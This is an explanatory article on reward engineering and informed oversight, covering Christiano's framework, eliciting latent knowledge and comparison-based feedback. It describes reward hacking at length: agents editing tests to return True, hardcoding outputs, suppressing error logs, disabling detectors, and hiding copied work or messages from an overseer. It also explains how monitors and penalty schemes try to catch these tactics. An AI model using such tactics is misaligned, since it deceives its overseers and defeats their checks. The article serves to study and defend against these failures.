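# The reward engineering problem: designing feedback so that high reward implies good behaviour

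## The problem: a reward for behaviour that has no simple score

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a scoring procedure turns its behaviour into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward engineering problem is how to choose rewards when good behaviour has no simple measure, so that an agent that learns to score highly also behaves as its designers want. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the problem this name in the mid-2010s, taking the term from Daniel Dewey's *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014).

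The method is nearly as old as the computer. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019), Alan Turing suggested it in 1948 but did little to develop it, and Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated it in a neural network on a digital computer in 1954.

### What training reinforces

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a software project's files and run commands. Its developers might give it a bug report and a suite of tests, small programs that run the project's code and check the output, and reward it when every test passes. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the transcript is the record of everything the agent saw and did in that episode, including each edit and error message. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping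 from past actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action.

Rewards can come at every step or once at the end. In the general case, which Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, set out, training aims at the highest expected return, a discounted sum of rewards:

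G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In one example, an agent moves around a grid, earning +10 for a step onto the goal square and −1 for any other step. For the coding agent, a single reward at the end is enough, 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fail.

This number goes to the training algorithm, and the agent doesn't need to see it. The algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring transcripts more likely and the actions in low-scoring ones less likely. The developers' intentions affect the update only through the score.

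But the coding agent has a second way to make the tests pass, which is to alter them. In the bluntest version, the agent rewrites each test so that it returns True whatever the program does. It can also leave the test files alone and hardcode the answers they expect, a trick that *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, covers along with edits to the tests. Suppose that an honest attempt passes 30% of the time and that tampering always works. If the agent tampers in a fraction p of its episodes, its average reward is

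0.3(1 − p) + p = 0.3 + 0.7p

and this rises with p all the way to p = 1. An agent that tampers once in a hundred episodes averages 0.307, and one that always tampers averages 1. A repaired program and a gutted test file send the training algorithm the same number, so it strengthens both habits, and tampering wins out because it fails less. (An agent too weak to stumble on tampering never gets reinforced for it, so a bad reward can look fine for as long as the agent is not very good.)

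A formal reward is someone's attempt to capture an informal intention, but training works on the formal version. A system that exploits the difference is therefore not malfunctioning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes such an exploit as "a valid strategy like any other for achieving reward". Researchers call this reward hacking. According to NIST, the US government's standards institute, developers of leading language models began to encounter it as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development.

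Locking the test files prevents an agent from editing them, but it can still hardcode the expected outputs. Even an agent that does neither may write code nobody can maintain, or break a feature that no test covers, and still receive a reward of 1. Software is also a relatively easy case because it comes with tests. Games have scores and winners, as Leike and colleagues point out, but answering emails or running a business does not come with a reward function. The objective can be learned only through the intentions of the person who wants the work done.

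### Dewey's principle

Dewey's reward engineering principle states that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing their rewards well becomes more important and more difficult.

The stakes are likely to rise with autonomy because, as Amodei and colleagues argue, people have a chance to catch the errors of a system that only makes recommendations, while a system that acts directly on the world can do harm before anyone can correct it. The difficulty is likely to rise too, because a more complex agent has more strategies available, and any of them might earn a high score in a way nobody intended. Amodei and colleagues compare this to the way bugs multiply as a program grows. For example, a model with a command line can edit the tests, which it could not do if it only filled in the body of one function.

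Leike and colleagues expect more capable agents to behave in more surprising ways, but they add that such agents may also be better at avoiding unsafe states. Still, the principle rules out assuming that a reward that worked for one agent will keep working for its successor.

### Christiano's statement of the problem

Christiano's version fits in a few lines. An agent A interacts with an environment for one episode and produces a transcript τ. An evaluation takes τ and returns a reward r between 0 and 1, and training pushes A towards higher r. The evaluation may use any tool at hand, and it may include any number of calls to another agent H, the overseer. Christiano assumes that H is smarter than A and that H makes good decisions. The task is to design the evaluation so that A's best strategy is to make good decisions too. With E for the evaluation and π for a policy, the requirement reads:

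if π maximises the average of E(τ) over the transcripts it produces, then π behaves well.

It matters that E scores the whole transcript. Much of reinforcement learning theory uses rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and no such reward can capture some simple instructions. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example "always go in the same direction". On a circular track, an agent can follow this instruction by always going left or always going right. If both are to earn the maximum reward, a step left must be worth as much as a step right at every point on the track, so an agent that goes back and forth also earns the maximum. A score for the whole transcript avoids this problem because it can be 1 if every step went the same way and 0 otherwise.

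Leike and colleagues use a similar construction to show that, wherever good behaviour is possible, some reward function would produce it. The function rewards the agent only when its history belongs to the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended. But nobody can write this set down, and evaluating open-ended tasks requires H to look at a history and judge whether it belongs.

The requirement as stated concerns the best strategy. Christiano also gives a broader version that is harder to meet, which is that if A learns to get a high reward, people should be happy with what it does. Suppose an evaluation gives 1.0 to an honest repair and 0.95 to well-disguised tampering. The best strategy is honest, so the requirement holds. But trained agents are rarely optimal, and if disguised tampering is much easier to learn than debugging, training may well settle on tampering. A usable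 reward has to score good behaviour clearly higher than everything else the agent might find.

### What a smarter overseer settles

Because of the assumption about H, the designer doesn't have to write human values down as a formula, or even say in general what makes a patch good. The evaluation can consist of showing H the transcript and asking how good the behaviour was. In the coding example, H reads the list of changes, finds the test file that now returns True, and gives a score near 0, even though nobody wrote a rule about test files.

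Even if the overseer H is smarter than the agent A, H's judgment still has to be turned into a number that rewards the right behaviour. H can also misjudge an action, because A may know something about how it produced the action that H does not. Finding such an overseer is a further problem once agents are more capable than the people training them.

Leike and colleagues rely on a different assumption, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. A user who could not have written the patch may still be able to tell whether the program now works. They grant that the assumption fails for some tasks. Checking a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as answering the question, though they expect checking to be easier than answering once the agent also has to explain its answer. The overseer need not be smarter than A overall, but it does need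 to be good at checking, which is harder when an agent has learned to disguise its tampering.

Christiano also allows for an evaluation that may take too much work to run for every episode. H might spend a week on a single transcript. This separates the question of what a correct reward would be from the question of how to provide it in practice. Amodei and colleagues (Christiano among them) discuss the second question under the name of scalable oversight. They suggest that a designer would like to maximise something like how happy a user would be after examining the result in detail for a few hours, but training involves far too many episodes for that. One framework they propose is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes and has to learn which more readily available signals predict it. Christiano's *Reward engineering*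 describes the simplest way to do this, which is to train a learner to predict human judgments and use the predictions in their place.

A predictor of this sort is called a reward model. It makes training practical, but it also adds another source of error. If the reward model has learned that patches with long, confident descriptions tend to get good marks, the coding agent will learn to write such descriptions.

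### Where the reward can come from

Christiano lists three ways to get a reward from H. In direct supervision, H estimates how good A's transcript was, and that estimate is the reward. H may also compare two transcripts and pick the better one, as a senior programmer might choose between two patches.

In imitation learning, H performs the task, and A earns reward for producing transcripts that look like H's. One version trains another model to distinguish A's transcripts from H's and rewards A whenever that model classifies one of A's transcripts as H's.

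Inverse reinforcement learning also begins with H performing the task, but an algorithm then looks for a reward function that H's behaviour comes close to maximising. Abel and Herrmann define the input as an environment and some behaviour, and the output as a reward function that explains the behaviour. The designers use the function the algorithm finds to score A.

Developers who train language models today more often sort rewards by who or what judges the output. With human feedback, people rate the model's answers or choose between them. In the usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a model of those preferences, which then acts as the reward function (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*).

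AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model, which often applies a list of written principles. The practice goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a recent version for domains where the criteria vary and there is often no reference answer. The reward model takes in the question, the candidate answers and the principles, and generates the reward from them. Some of the difficulty of designing a reward therefore moves into writing the principles. In a preliminary experiment, principles that the models had written for themselves barely improved the quality of the rewards, while a filtered set improved it significantly. *RewardAnything* (2025), which presents another reward model that follows plain-language principles, leaves open how much small changes in wording alter the scores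 and whether someone could deliberately manipulate the principles.

Human and AI feedback are both direct supervision in Christiano's sense. They differ in who or what serves as H, and neither a human nor an AI overseer is sure to be smarter than the agent. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with an answer key or, for the coding agent, the test suite, so scoring needs no overseer. Such checks take few resources to run and give the same result every time, so developers can run them on every episode. But whoever writes the tests has to decide what counts as success before the agent acts, and a pass or fail result leaves out most of the transcript, including the agent's edit to the test file.

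## What the overseer must know to score an action correctly

Christiano assumes that the overseer H is smarter than the agent A. But to score an action correctly, H must also know whatever A knows about it, and being smarter does not guarantee that. Christiano calls the task of meeting this condition the informed oversight problem.

### Why a better-informed overseer is enough

Let U be the true value of an action, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither A nor H observes U directly. A has some information I_A when it chooses the action, and H has information I_H when it gives the score. The score is H's best estimate of U:

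R = E[U | I_H]

The right-hand side is the average of U over the possibilities that H's information leaves open. Training pushes A towards actions with a high expected score, so what matters is how high R will be on average, given I_A. Now suppose that H knows everything A knows. The law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability theory, then gives

E[R | I_A] = E[ E[U | I_H] | I_A ] = E[U | I_A]

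The score A expects for an action equals the value A expects the action to have, so if A picks the action it expects to score best, it also picks the best one as far as it can tell.

For example, suppose a coding agent, A, thinks its patch has a 60% chance of fixing a bug. H knows this too, and can run a further test that A cannot. If the patch passes, H will be certain that it works. If it fails, H will put the chance that it works at 20%. A considers the two results equally likely, so it expects a score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which matches its original estimate.

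H doesn't have to be right every time. It can overrate a bad patch, as long as A could not have seen the mistake coming. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, expresses this by requiring H's score to be an "efficient estimate" of the value relative to A, much as a price in an efficient market is one that a trader cannot predict to be too high or too low. (The derivation also assumes that H reasons well and that A and H start from the same background beliefs.)

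### What A learns by producing the action

The equality fails when A has relevant information that H lacks. A is especially likely to have such information about its own actions, because the computation that produced an action is evidence about how good the action is, and H may never see that computation.

Christiano's example is plagiarism. Someone asks A for an original picture, and A modifies an existing one. A needs to look at only one picture, but H would have to consider every picture A might have copied to establish that the result is not derivative. H could be a far better artist than A and still not recognise the source. If H gives the copy 0.9 because it looks fresh and skilful, A can expect that reward for a picture it has every reason to consider worthless.

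Arbital adds cases from outside art. In one, A solves a whole Sudoku puzzle but shows H only some of the entries, which are good only if they belong to a full solution. H can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions H finds will not match A's entries, so H cannot tell whether those entries belong to one. In another, A has to produce a cat picture with no hidden message. H can't distinguish a clean picture from one with a message, so H has to give both the same score.

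A commenter on Arbital points out that the Sudoku and picture cases differ in what A can prove. In the Sudoku case, A can prove that its entries are good by showing the rest of the solution, and it is easy to give A a reason to do so. In the picture case, a short proof can show that the picture contains a hidden message, but not that it contains none. H therefore needs evidence against the action, which A has no reason to volunteer. Realistic tasks will involve arguments for and against an action, so an overseer needs some way to obtain the arguments against it.

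Christiano also built a model that lets us count the work each side has to do. It uses an oracle O, a black box that takes a string of bits and returns another of the same length. A receives a string x and has to return a string y. The answer passes the test if y is ten times as long as x and O(y) begins with x. O's outputs look random, except that for any string z of the right length, y = O(zxx) passes the test, where zxx is z followed by two copies of x. A passing answer counts as good unless it was produced this way. Answers produced this way are worthless by definition and correspond to the copied picture.

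Let x be 10 bits long, so that y has 100. An honest agent tries one y after another, each with a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance of passing, so it needs about 1,024 queries on average. A cheating agent picks any z and asks for O(zxx), which takes one query. H can confirm with one query that O(y) begins with x. But to rule out cheating, H has to check that no z leads to this y. Since zxx has 100 bits and the two copies of x take up 20 of them, z has 80, and H may have to try up to 2⁸⁰ values, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. With a million times as many queries as the honest agent uses, H could try about one in a quadrillion of them. If H rewards every answer that passes the simple test, a cheating agent gets the same reward as an honest one with about a thousandth of the queries.

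### Showing H how A chose

In the oracle model, a list of A's queries would be enough to solve the problem. If H sees that A asked for O(zxx) and returned the result, H knows that A cheated. The same approach can work for pictures. Many neural networks use an attention mechanism, which determines which parts of the input the network uses at each step. If A attended to a particular painting while drawing, the designers can show H that painting.

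But A may have memorised the painting during training. The knowledge is then stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and no look-up appears in the transcript. To find that knowledge, H has to understand how A's network stores and uses what it has learned. Arbital therefore objects that this remedy depends on the details of A's mental architecture, and would prefer a method that assumes little about them.

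H can also have access to data without understanding it. Christiano later gave the example of an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. H might see every bit that crosses the network and still be unable to tell harmless traffic from an attack. If A understands the traffic and H does not, H can miss a problem just as easily as if some of the traffic were hidden. If A writes out its reasoning in plain language, H has something easier to read, but this helps only as long as training gives A no reason to leave things out.

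### Rewarding explanations

Another approach is to have A produce an explanation along with each action, for instance by pointing out similarities between its picture and the pictures it trained on. A needs a reason to make the explanation useful, so the designers might reward it for

H's evaluation of the action + λ × informativeness of the explanation

where λ sets how much the explanation counts. Suppose that an original picture gets an evaluation of 0.7 and that its explanation tells H little, so its informativeness is 0. A copy gets 0.9 if H does not know its source and 0 if H does, and naming the source has an informativeness of 1. A's options are then worth:

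| What A does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Draws an original picture | 0.7 |
| Copies and hides the source | 0.9 |
| Copies and names the source | λ |

If λ is below 0.9, A does best to copy and hide the source. If λ is above 0.9, A does best to copy and confess, because derivative work gives it something informative to reveal. No value of λ makes the original picture the best choice. A comment on Arbital generalizes the second failure, saying that an agent that also picks the action will pick actions that are rich in information.

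Designers could instead separate the two objectives, rewarding the action only for H's final evaluation and the explanation only for how much it informs H. If the explaining part of the system has access to all the information the acting part had, it will name the source, so the copy will score 0 and the original will win with 0.7. But the reward for the action now favours copies that the explainer cannot trace. If one network does both jobs, training may push it to store what it copies in a form that the explaining part can't read. If two networks do them, the explainer has to find out what information the other one has, which is the same problem H had.

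William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, proposes letting H learn from one episode to the next. H evaluates each action before reading its explanation, using what it learned from all the earlier explanations, and A gets the bonus only for information that is new to H. With λ = 0.5 and the same numbers, the first copy with a named source earns 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, more than a copy with a hidden source earns. The second time A tries the same thing, H recognises it and A gets 0 for both the action and the explanation, so the original picture, at 0.7, is now the better choice. Because each action is its own episode, A has no incentive to withhold an explanation so that it can reuse a trick later.

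The scheme works only if the explanations generalise. If A names the one painting it copied, H learns to catch copies of that painting, and A can copy a different one. H needs to learn something that applies to the whole class of tricks, such as a sign of copying in A's computation. Saunders acknowledges that some deceptive actions may have no explanation of this kind. He also expects training to be harder, since A gets a high reward for each type of explanation only once. A may also be able to carry out a trick long before it can explain it, and it would be misaligned in the meantime without anyone being able to tell.

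### Penalties for rare detections

Under another proposal, H misses most bad actions but punishes the ones it catches heavily enough to compensate. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham argued that a punishment must be larger when it is less certain. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, by William Saunders, applies this to training agents. H needs a check with any nonzero probability of catching a forbidden action, and imposes a penalty inversely proportional to that probability.

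For plagiarism, H could compare A's work with a random selection of books from the library. Take the earlier numbers, with 0.7 for original work, 0.9 for an undetected copy and 0 for a detected one. If H detects copies with probability p, a copy earns 0.9(1 − p) on average, and copying pays as long as

0.9(1 − p) > 0.7

which holds for any p below 2/9, or about 22%. If H catches only 1% of copies, a score of 0 is far too mild. With a penalty of K for each detected copy, copying stops paying when

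0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01K < 0.7

so K has to exceed 19.1.

This calculation assumes that H never accuses an honest agent. If H also flags original work 1% of the time, original work earns 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.01K. The penalty then lowers both averages by the same amount, and copying stays ahead by about 0.2 however large K is. If H flags original work half as often as copies, the penalty can still deter copying, but it has to be about twice as large, roughly 39. The penalty can therefore work even if H misses most copies, as long as H flags copies more often than original work.

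Saunders also applies the method to the oracle model, where H tests one random z in each episode. If only one z leads to A's answer, H will find it with probability 2⁻⁸⁰, and with the scores above, the penalty would have to exceed about 2.4 × 10²³. A training run of a billion episodes would almost certainly never include a detection, so A could not learn to avoid the penalty by trial and error. Saunders therefore has to assume that A correctly models how the reward works, including the penalty it has never received, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee.

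Even an agent that understands the penalty may respond to it badly when it isn't sure what H will flag. Saunders describes an agent that can write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post but doesn't have time to read the whole library. An essay on Shakespeare is much more likely to resemble an existing book by accident, so the agent picks the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. The agent also has a reason to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. If H knew the chance of detecting each action, it could scale the penalty so that the expected penalty depended only on the probability that the action was forbidden. H will rarely know this, so Saunders suggests using a lower bound, which removes some of the excess caution.

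### Why H cannot simply reject what it does not understand

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Christiano why the problem needs such elaborate remedies. He suggested that H could give a low score to any action whose rationale it can't see. A would then be limited to actions that H understands, but A's developers could later build a stronger overseer to widen that range.

Christiano's answer was about competitiveness, the requirement that a safely trained agent be about as capable and cheap as one trained without the safeguards. Some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and Christiano thinks such regularities matter a great deal to intelligent behaviour. An AI might recommend a particle accelerator design based on physics that no human can follow. If H rejects every such proposal, the agent can never use part of what it has learned, while a rival trained without the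 restriction can. A stronger overseer may eventually understand today's proposal, but by then the agent will have more sophisticated ones.

Dai then asked why H could not approve an action because it visibly works, even if H doesn't know why it works. Christiano replied that this returns H to the original difficulty, because A may know that the result only looks good. If H gives the security agent a high reward whenever no attack seems to have taken place, training will search for actions that lead H to conclude there was no attack, such as disabling the detectors. Actions also don't divide neatly into those H understands and those it doesn't. H understands some of the many consequences of any real action, but can't rule out others it hasn't thought of.

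Dai also suggested a reason why A would come to know more than a smarter overseer. A has learned from all its training data, while H approaches each action with a fixed stock of knowledge, so perhaps H should get access to the training data too. Christiano agreed that this access gives reason for hope, but saw no guarantee that H would learn everything from the data that A did. H needs to know the facts that A knows, but doesn't need to understand A completely. Christiano gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though the user would find it hard to choose the line by hand.

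### Human feedback on a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models reinforcement learning from human feedback when the agent sees the full state of its environment but the human overseer sees only part of it, such as a log file. The overseer forms a belief about what happened and compares episodes by how valuable they seem. Standard training treats these comparisons as if the overseer had seen everything, so it maximises J_obs, the average value that the agent's behaviour appears to have, instead of J, the average value it really has.

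The two can differ because H overestimates some episodes and underestimates others. Write E⁺ for the average overestimate and E⁻ for the average underestimate. For any policy π,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

A policy that maximizes J_obs but not J has a higher J_obs and a lower J than one that maximizes J but not J_obs, so the left-hand side is larger for it. Its E⁺ must be higher, or its E⁻ lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call a higher E⁺ deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better by making H overestimate it more. They call a lower E⁻ overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that H will underestimate it less. They prove that, when the state fully determines what H sees, a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J must show at least one of the two.

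In one example of inflation, an agent has to install graphics software and can suppress error messages. When the log contains no message, the overseer, H, thinks that the agent either hid a failure, with probability p, or never tried. Suppose that not trying is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. H then values a silent log at −6p, so the agent scores higher by showing a failure than by hiding it only if H is very suspicious of silence, with p above 5/6. Too much suspicion, however, leads to overjustification. If H doubts that a quiet installation took place, the agent will print a long log that H would rather not read.

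One remedy is to model what H believes and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated settings. The standard method chose a suboptimal action in all four, while the corrected method chose the best action in three, though they attributed one of those three to luck. The correction can fail because the feedback may not contain enough information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so we can learn only an average value for the two cases from H's comparisons. A reward function that strongly favours suppression can therefore fit the feedback perfectly, and more data will not rule it out.

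The method also requires a model of H's beliefs about the whole environment, but people do not form such beliefs in complex settings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead uses features of an episode. It models H's evaluation as the sum of the features' values, each weighted by the extent to which H believes the feature is present. This covers an overseer who sees everything but misreads it, as well as one who sees too little.

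Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, try to supply the missing evidence by training a second model, the monitor, to read the full transcript and report deception. A fixed verifier checks each report and turns the confirmed ones into penalties for the agent. The agent does best to be honest if the expected penalty exceeds what it gains by misleading its evaluator, the same kind of condition as in Saunders's scheme. If the monitor receives c for correctly reporting deception, receives 0 for correctly clearing an honest agent, and loses c for any wrong report, then a correct report is always better for it by at least c. Verifier errors of size ε can reduce that difference by at most 2ε, so the monitor still does best to report correctly when ε is below c/2. The penalty must also remain large enough to deter the agent.

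In experiments with small language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task. It also raised the rate of success without deception over the strongest alternatives, by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task. The gains remained when a weaker model monitored a stronger agent. This is good evidence that a monitor can help when H has not read the transcript. But the verifier confirms deception only when the transcript contains evidence of it, and copying a picture from memory may leave none.

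### Eliciting latent knowledge

If the evidence exists only inside A, H has to get it out of A. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Christiano founded, made this its central problem in a December 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. LessWrong's *Eliciting latent knowledge* quotes the report's main example, a model that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may contain information about the tampering, since it needs that information to predict the images, but the images don't reveal it. The task is to train the model to report such facts.

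An obvious method, rewarding the model for correct answers to questions the trainers can already answer, would reward two kinds of model equally. One reports what it believes. The other, which the report calls a human simulator, gives the answer it predicts a human would reach from the available evidence. Their answers differ when the camera footage misleads the human, which is when the answer matters most. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for proposed solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved two years later.

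Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. Their counterpart to the human simulator is the evaluation simulator, an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator believes to be true. They prove two results about agents that perform optimally in training.

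In the first result, the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect always overlooks one type of bug. An agent that reports those bugs loses reward, so every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator, which predicts the engineer's labels. The second result concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, for instance on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer. Honest reporting and predicting the engineer's labels then earn the same reward throughout training. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well, it may produce either one.

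The second theorem depends on that indifference. It does not rule out methods that favour honest agents on other grounds, such as by examining the agent's internals, and it gives no estimate of how often ordinary training would produce a simulator. Friedl and colleagues also assume that humans and the agent describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, it may be unclear what counts as an honest answer.

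Experiments have not yet produced a reliable way around this problem. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) examines methods for steering models on tasks that humans cannot supervise. Some methods use no labels, and others train on easy questions in the hope that the model will generalise to hard ones. On datasets built around three realistic challenges, no technique performed reliably well, though combining methods sometimes helped.

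ARC now hopes to collect A's knowledge while A is acquiring it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, explains that cryptographic arguments suggest it is infeasible to extract every fact from a finished network. The plan is therefore to watch training and pass each new piece of structure in the weights to a separate procedure that estimates how the model will behave. If the model learns that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, the estimator gains that fact too, and a plan that exploits it will raise the estimated risk. An overseer built on this estimator would be "epistemically competitive" with the model, which is close to what the iterated-expectations argument requires of H.

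So far ARC has an estimator for simple networks with random weights that is more efficient than running the network on sample inputs. It has no worked-out method for identifying the structure that training adds, and according to the account, the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example. A related idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, such as a reassuring image from a hacked camera. ARC has mostly set this idea aside while it works on why models perform well.

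## Direct supervision: turning judgments into a reward

An overseer H that knows enough to judge an action still has to give the training algorithm a number. Christiano describes six difficulties in getting good numbers from H, a problem he considers the more straightforward part of reward engineering. For simplicity, he assumes the agent chooses a single action a and receives a reward R(a). H works out R(a) for each action as the agent chooses it, so nobody has to write a fast program that can score any possible action.

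### Consequences that arrive too late

A patch that passes its tests today may cause trouble for whoever maintains the program in three years. An agent could in principle learn to avoid this if its reward came three years later, but nobody can train it on thousands of three-year episodes. Christiano gives the example of basic science that eventually improves cancer treatment. An agent rewarded for human happiness would have to wait decades to learn whether such research had been worth doing.

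Alternatively, H can score an action by the consequences it expects, which requires H to predict what will happen and judge how good that would be. If H thinks that a patch has an 80% chance of lasting, which would be worth 1, and a 20% chance of needing a rewrite, which would leave it worth 0.3, the reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. The designers can improve the forecast by carrying out the action first and showing H the short-term results, such as a week of error logs. But the agent gets no credit for benefits that H fails to foresee, so it learns to plan only as far ahead as H can predict.

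### Comparing instead of rating

People are bad at giving consistent numbers. Take two patches with true values of 0.70 and 0.72, and let each of H's ratings have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error in the difference between the ratings then has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the better patch gets the higher rating with probability

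Φ(0.02 / 0.141) ≈ 0.56

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is hardly better than tossing a coin.

If H looks at both patches side by side, much of what made the ratings unreliable, such as how strict H feels that day, affects both patches equally and cancels out. If the comparison has an error of only 0.01, H picks the better patch with probability Φ(0.02 / 0.01) ≈ 0.98. To do as well with separate ratings, H would have to average 200 ratings of each patch.

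Christiano therefore has H supply a comparison function C(a, a′), which gives how much better a is than a′. Swapping the actions reverses the sign, so C(a′, a) = −C(a, a′). One agent proposes a and receives C(a, a′) as its reward, while another proposes a′ and receives C(a′, a). This works even when H's preferences form a cycle. If H prefers patch X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, all by the same amount, no set of scores can represent those preferences. The game still has an equilibrium, in which each agent proposes each patch a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors, and neither agent proposes a patch that loses to all three. However, the designers can often carry out only one of the two actions, so H has to guess what the other would have led to.

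In the experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), numerical scores were often significantly noisier than comparisons. A score out of 100 carries more information than a choice between two options, so comparisons give better estimates only if their noise is low enough. Designers can't get the same benefit by collecting scores and sorting them, because scores and comparisons have different kinds of error, as the experiments in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) show. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged paintings both ways, and they agreed more when comparing than when scoring in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour, which fits the idea that comparisons help most when the criterion is vague.

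The evidence on AI judges is more mixed. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five models on 403 pairs of answers, where only one answer in each pair made appropriate use of what was known about the user. When the models rated each answer from 1 to 5, they rated the better one higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and rated the worse one higher in only 1.1%. When they compared the two answers directly, they chose the better one 89.0% of the time. Direct comparison resolved most of the ties correctly but produced far more wrong verdicts than the ratings had.

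Forcing a judge to pick a winner seems to do harm when the answers are almost equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models compared answers whose ratings differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and they often changed their pick when the comparison was repeated. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), AI judges are also more easily swayed by an assertive tone or extra length when they compare answers than when they rate them. Christiano's comparison function avoids part of the problem, because H can report a difference close to 0 instead of naming a winner.

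### A yardstick for uncertain values

H needs a unit to report how much better one action is than another. Christiano calls this a yardstick, and his first example is a dollar in the user's bank account. H could ask how many dollars would make the user indifferent between a and a′. But a dollar means less to someone who has just gained many, so it is more exact to ask what chance of getting a instead of a′ would be worth one dollar. If the answer is 1 in 500, C(a, a′) is 500.

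If the agent knows what H values, the choice of unit doesn't change which action is best. Switching from dollars to cents, for example, multiplies every reward by 100. But an agent that is unsure about H's values has to weigh several possibilities against each other, and the choice of unit affects how much each one counts.

For example, let a minute of H's time be worth 1 point. The agent is 99% sure that H also values a dollar at 1 point, but there is a 1% chance that H has decided dollars are nearly worthless, at 0.001 points each. In the likely case, a is better than a′ by 10 points, or $10. In the unlikely case, a′ is better by 10 points, which now comes to $10,000. Measured in dollars, the expected advantage of a is

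0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −90.1

so the agent picks a′, which is almost certainly the worse action. As the value of a dollar in the unlikely case approaches 0, that case comes to outweigh everything else.

Christiano suggests a yardstick with a more stable value, such as a basket that includes some of the user's time and a small share of the day's income. In the example, a basket of one dollar and one minute is worth 2 points in the likely case and 1.001 in the unlikely one. The expected advantage of a is then 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 9.99, or about 4.9 baskets, so the agent picks a. The basket reduces the distortion but does not remove it, because possibilities in which H cares less about the basket still get more weight. Christiano hopes that all sensible yardsticks will lead to similar behaviour, and treats a large difference in the behaviour they produce as a sign that the designers need to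 think again.

When one agent serves many users, the unit used to measure value also affects whose interests count for more. If the unit is dollars, a small convenience for a rich user can outweigh a serious need of a poor one, because the rich user would pay more.

### Rare decisions with high stakes

An agent that handles a company's purchases might make 10,000 decisions worth one cent each for every decision worth $100. Each kind is worth $100 in total, so the agent should learn to do both well. But if the designers scale the rewards so that a large decision counts as 1, a small one counts as 0.0001, too little to have much effect on learning. Large decisions are also so rare that 1,000 episodes have only about a 10% chance of including one.

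Christiano's remedy is importance sampling. The designers train on high-stakes decisions more often than they occur in reality, and scale down the rewards to compensate. Each reward gets multiplied by the decision's real frequency divided by its frequency in training. If half of the training episodes are of each kind, the rewards become:

small decision: $0.01 × (10,000/10,001) ÷ ½ ≈ $0.02

large decision: $100 × (1/10,001) ÷ ½ ≈ $0.02

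Every episode now has a reward of about two cents, and the average over all episodes is the same as before, so the best policy doesn't change. (If large and small decisions were about equally common, the designers could simply neglect the small ones.)

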